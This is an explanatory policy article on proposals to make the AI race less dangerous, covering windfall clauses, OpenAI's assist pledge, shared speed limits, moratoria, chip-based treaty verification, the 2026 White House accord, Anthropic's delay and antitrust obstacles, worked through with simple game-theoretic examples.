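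## Proposals to share or slow the AI race

Some proposals to make the AI race less dangerous would divide the winnings among the rivals, so that losing matters less and a developer has less reason to cut corners. Others would limit the pace of development, so that nobody has to hurry to keep up.

| Proposal | What the rivals share | When it takes effect | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Profits | After someone has won | Courts |
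| Stop-and-assist promise | The last stretch of the race | When one rival is close to winning | The company that made the promise |
| Common limit on research | The pace | From the start | A regulator, or the companies themselves |
| Moratorium or treaty | The pace | From the start | Other states, with the help of inspectors |

Whether a rival would gain by joining depends mainly on how far ahead it is and how dangerous it thinks the race would be.

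### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way to spread the gains from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, work out how it would affect safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* models an AI race in which each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A firm's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest firm wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

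Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Winning safely is worth 100, and a firm gets nothing if its rival wins or a disaster happens. To overtake the leader, the follower must choose a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. It will do so whenever it can, because even a small chance of a safe win is better than nothing. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time.

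Now suppose that both firms have promised to give away a fraction τ of the prize, and that each values money given to good causes at 80 percent of money it keeps. The follower gains something if the leader wins safely, so it has less reason to overtake. The leader's safety rises to

0.2 × (1 − 0.2 × τ) / (1 − τ)

until it reaches 1.

| Share of the prize given away | Leader's safety | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain |
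|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 36% | 32 | 14 |
| 80% | 84% | 71 | 54 |
| 100% | 100% | 80 | 80 |

Both firms gain, even though the leader knew it would win. A leader that is ahead by 0.9 has less to gain. It can already choose 90 percent safety and expects a payoff of 90, so it would refuse to give everything away and be left with 80. But a promise to give away about 12 percent would let it choose full safety and leave it with about 98. Bova and colleagues find that firms join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

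The clause's effect on safety depends on whether the firms care about the causes that receive the donations. If they placed no value on the donations, the clause would not change safety, because winning would still be the only way to gain. Paying part of the prize to the losing firm would avoid this problem.

Each firm would also like its rivals to promise to share their profits while it keeps its own. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor has signed. Enforcement is harder, because the clause binds only after someone has won, and O'Keefe's group warned that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Courts could probably collect from a company that had merely become very rich, but not from one with a decisive advantage.

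How much the loser must receive depends on the size of the prize. In the earlier example from Tan's model, in which deploying AGI costs 20 and the first deployment ends in ruin half the time, each player rushes to deploy if AGI is worth more than

20 / (0.5 × (1 − 2S))

where S is the loser's share. This threshold is 40 if the loser gets nothing, 80 if it gets a quarter and 200 if it gets 40 percent. With an equal split, no prize is large enough to start a rush. If ruin would cost each player 1,000, the loser must get more than 49 percent to rule out every case in which the players rush at an expected loss.

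Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that such remedies need an authority that can force the winner to pay, and that no such authority exists above states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary matchmaker that would help AI labs share data and computing power, charge them for the danger from the resulting speed-up, and spend the money on safety research. It would shut out any lab that bypassed it.

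Labs would use the matchmaker only while its fee was lower than the cost of arranging a deal themselves. The fee has to rise with how bad a catastrophe would be, but the cost of arranging a deal does not rise with it. If labs think a catastrophe would be bad enough, the right fee would exceed that cost and they would not use the matchmaker. The scheme also fails if the safety research it funds makes AI more capable, as some safety research does.

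### A promise to help the leader

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first and shared OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI left the terms to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Such a promise would take effect when the race is most dangerous, and both sides could gain. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, that the leader would win 80 percent of the time, and that racing to the end brings a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize. If they race, the leader can expect 40 and the follower 10. If the follower's help reduces the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, the two together can expect 90, and both are better off if the follower receives between 10 and 50.

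The charter did not specify a share, so a company that kept the promise would have to trust the leader or bargain late in the race. It would also have to decide for itself whether the trigger had occurred. If three labs seemed likely to succeed within two years, the promise would not determine which should stop. In late 2026, OpenAI was still competing with all its main rivals.

### A common speed limit

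A common rule on research speed takes effect before anyone has won, so it does not rely on the winner's generosity. In Gan's model, the common rule that is best for the labs stretches the takeoff to 69 months, but a milder rule captures part of the gain. If the labs may delay by at most a year, under the best rule they put 7.7 percent of their computing capacity into research instead of 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 percent, and the labs' combined expected value rises from 24 to about 49.

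Every lab gains if all of them comply. If all three cut their research share to 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 52 percent, compared with 68 percent if only one does. But as with other pledges not to race, each lab could gain by cheating, so somebody would have to check how the labs use their chips.

The rule would also have to specify whether "equal" means an equal share of each lab's capacity or an equal amount of computing. An equal share favours the lab with the most chips. In Gan's formula, a lab with twice a rival's capacity advances about 1.4 times as fast when both devote the same share to research. An equal amount would be fairer to the smaller lab, but the larger one would give up more and might refuse.

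### When states would accept a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in two states' interest to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. In their model, a state that races and wins creates a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, but a state that pauses to make its AI safe is more likely to lose.

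In a simplified version, two equal states value a safe win at 100 and a loss at 0, and a state that pauses while its rival races has a 10 percent chance of winning. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 50 and racing is worth 76.5 minus 13.5 percent of the harm the state would suffer in a catastrophe. The state therefore prefers to pause if that harm exceeds about 196. If the rival races, pausing gives up most of the state's chance of winning and lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 percent, so the state prefers to pause only if the harm exceeds about 2,170.

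Both states therefore race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about twice the value of the prize, and both pause if they think it would be more than about 22 times that value. Between these limits, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Sharing the winnings makes it easier for them to trust each other. If the loser received 30 instead of nothing, the lower limit would fall from 196 to 107.

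When one state is far ahead, the laggard may be the one that refuses to pause. Suppose that the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both raced or both paused, but only 70 percent of the time if it paused alone. If each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard expects 16.5 from racing against a paused leader and only 5 from pausing, so it will race. The leader would gain 34 if the laggard paused too, so it could pay the laggard more than the 11.5 the laggard would give up by pausing.

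Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people see a loss of control as increasingly harmful. They cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said that developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model's thresholds depend on what governments believe, and governments may weigh the danger differently from experts and the public.

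*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026), starts with a bleaker game between the United States and China. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

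### What a leader must be offered

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a treaty that states could verify through tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips. Suppose the treaty is worth 100 to each of two states, lasting dominance is worth 150, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race would end in catastrophe 10 percent of the time, a state that would otherwise win with probability p expects 135 × p from racing, so it will keep the treaty if p is below 74 percent.

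The same calculation shows whether a state that is already ahead would sign.

| Leader's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Leader's threat point | Laggard's threat point | Extra that the leader needs, beyond an equal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81 | 54 | Nothing |
| 80% | 108 | 27 | 8 |
| 95% | 128 | 7 | 28 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to get the leader to sign. If the laggard loses as much from a concession as the leader gains, even the concession in the last row would leave the laggard with 72 instead of 7. Without concessions, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would sign only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was at least 17 percent.

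Concessions cannot help if dominance is worth too much. If it were worth 300, the two states together would value the race at 270 and the treaty at only 200, so no division of the treaty's benefits would satisfy both. Aarne and Petrie estimate that dominance is worth 2 to 10 times as much as the treaty to a state that values each additional unit of resources equally, but they think real states care much less about gains beyond what they already have. They also note that states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 50 instead of 0 in the first example, an equal treaty would hold only while each state's chance of winning was below 61 percent.

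After the states have signed, p is the chance that a state that cheats would win, which depends on how quickly the other side notices. Inspectors could test a random sample of new chips. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

The devices could either report forbidden uses or block them. Reporting lets the other side respond quickly, but both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so a very fast race could start if the treaty collapsed. Blocking prevents most cheating, but a state that found a way around it could pull ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

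### Where things stood in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

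Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". The text leaves open whether these steps should later become law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. Even a law that made the four layers compulsory would still let each lab choose its speed.

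Governments have also made more general commitments. In November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) stated that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks of advanced AI alone.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called this substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. No rival had to do the same, so the delay resembles restraint by a single lab, which achieves little in Gan's model.

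Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. A lab can continue smaller experiments while a large training run waits, and much of its progress comes from such research.

Amodei spoke in favour of a joint pause in January, but in the November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He now prefers a slower race under law. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

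Lifland disagrees about the order of steps. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as competition with China allowed.

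### The legal obstacle

Competitors who agree to limit output or delay new products can break antitrust law, because their customers lose the benefits of competition. A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, but a promise to slow down if its rivals do the same could count as collusion. Antitrust law therefore hinders the mutual agreements that work best in the models.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American courts generally want more evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour, so the case may depend on what the leaders said to each other in private.

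Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance can tell companies which kinds of talks are acceptable while leaving regulators free to punish abuses, but it does not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers.

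Antitrust law already distinguishes between kinds of cooperation. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which qualifying research ventures and work on standards are judged by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. He suggests treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, although his model does not show that an exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

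Legislation would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty. Companies that obey a limit set by Congress on the pace of AI development are not colluding, and American law generally protects their right to lobby together for one.

### The case against a deal

A deal among today's leading companies could protect them from newer ones. If every lab slows down equally, the leaders stay ahead, and they may also help write the rules. In August 2026, the White House reviewed a framework for testing AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Publishing the rules and exempting small developers would reduce this danger, but an exemption large enough to let a newcomer catch up would also let it race.

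A common rule could also hurt users. Labs would have more computing capacity to serve customers with existing models, but better models would arrive later. Gan's calculations leave out these effects on users. Drug companies that pay rivals to delay cheaper medicines also benefit from their agreement, at patients' expense.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose that advanced AI would bring society the same benefit every year, that a catastrophe would destroy all of it, and that the interest rate is 5 percent. A one-year delay then loses about 5 percent of the total value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least about five percentage points. The 28-point reduction in Gan's main scenario is well above this threshold. If racing carried a risk of only 4 percent, a one-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed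 all of the risk.

States outside the agreement may gain the most from it, as outsiders do when some rivals in a contest merge. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In Gan's formula, a lab nine months ahead of an outsider has odds of about 2 to 1 of beating it. If the lab slows down by a year and the outsider does not, the outsider takes a three-month lead and becomes the slight favourite.

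China could join a deal, but the parties may struggle to agree on who should run it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) describes China's ambition to build alternative international institutions for governing AI. American companies could still accept a short common delay without China if it used up only part of their lead.
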